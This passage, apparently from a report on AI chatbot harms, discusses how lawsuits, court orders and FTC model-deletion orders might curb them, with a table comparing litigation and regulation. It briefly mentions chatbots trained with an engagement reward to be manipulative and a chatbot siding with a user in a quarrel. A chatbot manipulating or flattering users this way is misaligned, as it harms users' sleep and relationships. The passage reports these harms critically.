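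Awarding damages does not itself change the model, but a court can also order changes, sometimes quickly. In April 2026, within about a week of a woman suing OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep her alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Locking one account is much simpler than changing a model that millions of people use. Garcia asked for an order changing how Character.AI's chatbots worked. The company objected that this would violate users' right to receive speech, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*.

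The FTC has already made companies delete models. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos, and in 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected illegally from children. The FTC based both orders on how the companies obtained or used the data. It would need a different argument against a company that trained a manipulative chatbot on data it had proper consent to use.

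Deleting one version may also achieve little. Meta trains each version of its characters partly on conversations with the previous one, so a habit could survive in the next version. A company that kept its reward model could rebuild a deleted chatbot within weeks. An effective order would cover the reward model, its labels and any later versions trained on the chatbot's output. The company would then retrain from a checkpoint saved before it introduced the engagement reward, and an independent tester would check the result. Users could lose unrelated improvements, and some would grieve for the old version, as some did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

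### Lawsuits compared with regulation

| | Private lawsuits | Regulators and attorneys general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | *Garcia* took 15 months to settle; the OpenAI cases may take years | Italy blocked Replika in February 2023 but did not fine its maker until April 2025 |
| Evidence | Plaintiffs can demand relevant documents, but a settlement may keep them private | Agencies can often demand records before accusing anyone, but may have to keep them secret |
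| Deterrence | Awards can be large, unless the company is insolvent | Orders can protect every user, but fines may be small beside revenue |
| Who is left out | People with minor injuries or no proof of cause | Adults, where a rule protects only minors; people outside the agency's territory |

Legal pressure seems to change products. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats while it faced lawsuits and an FTC information order. We can't tell which of these mattered most, and the ban changed who could use the chatbots but may not have changed how the company trained them.

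Juries have also begun to find against social media companies over how their products are designed. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reports that such verdicts could force platforms to scale back or remove some features if appeals courts uphold them. Boies Schiller Flexner reports that Meta expects to win its appeal. Chatbot companies therefore don't yet know how much a similar defeat would cost them.

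Lawsuits work worst for small harms spread across many people. A lawyer is unlikely to spend years obtaining training records for someone who loses forty minutes of sleep a night, or who loses a friendship after a chatbot took their side in a quarrel. The friend, who may never have used the chatbot, has even less chance of finding a lawyer. A regulator is better placed to act, because the FTC's unfairness test can count a small harm to many people as a substantial injury.
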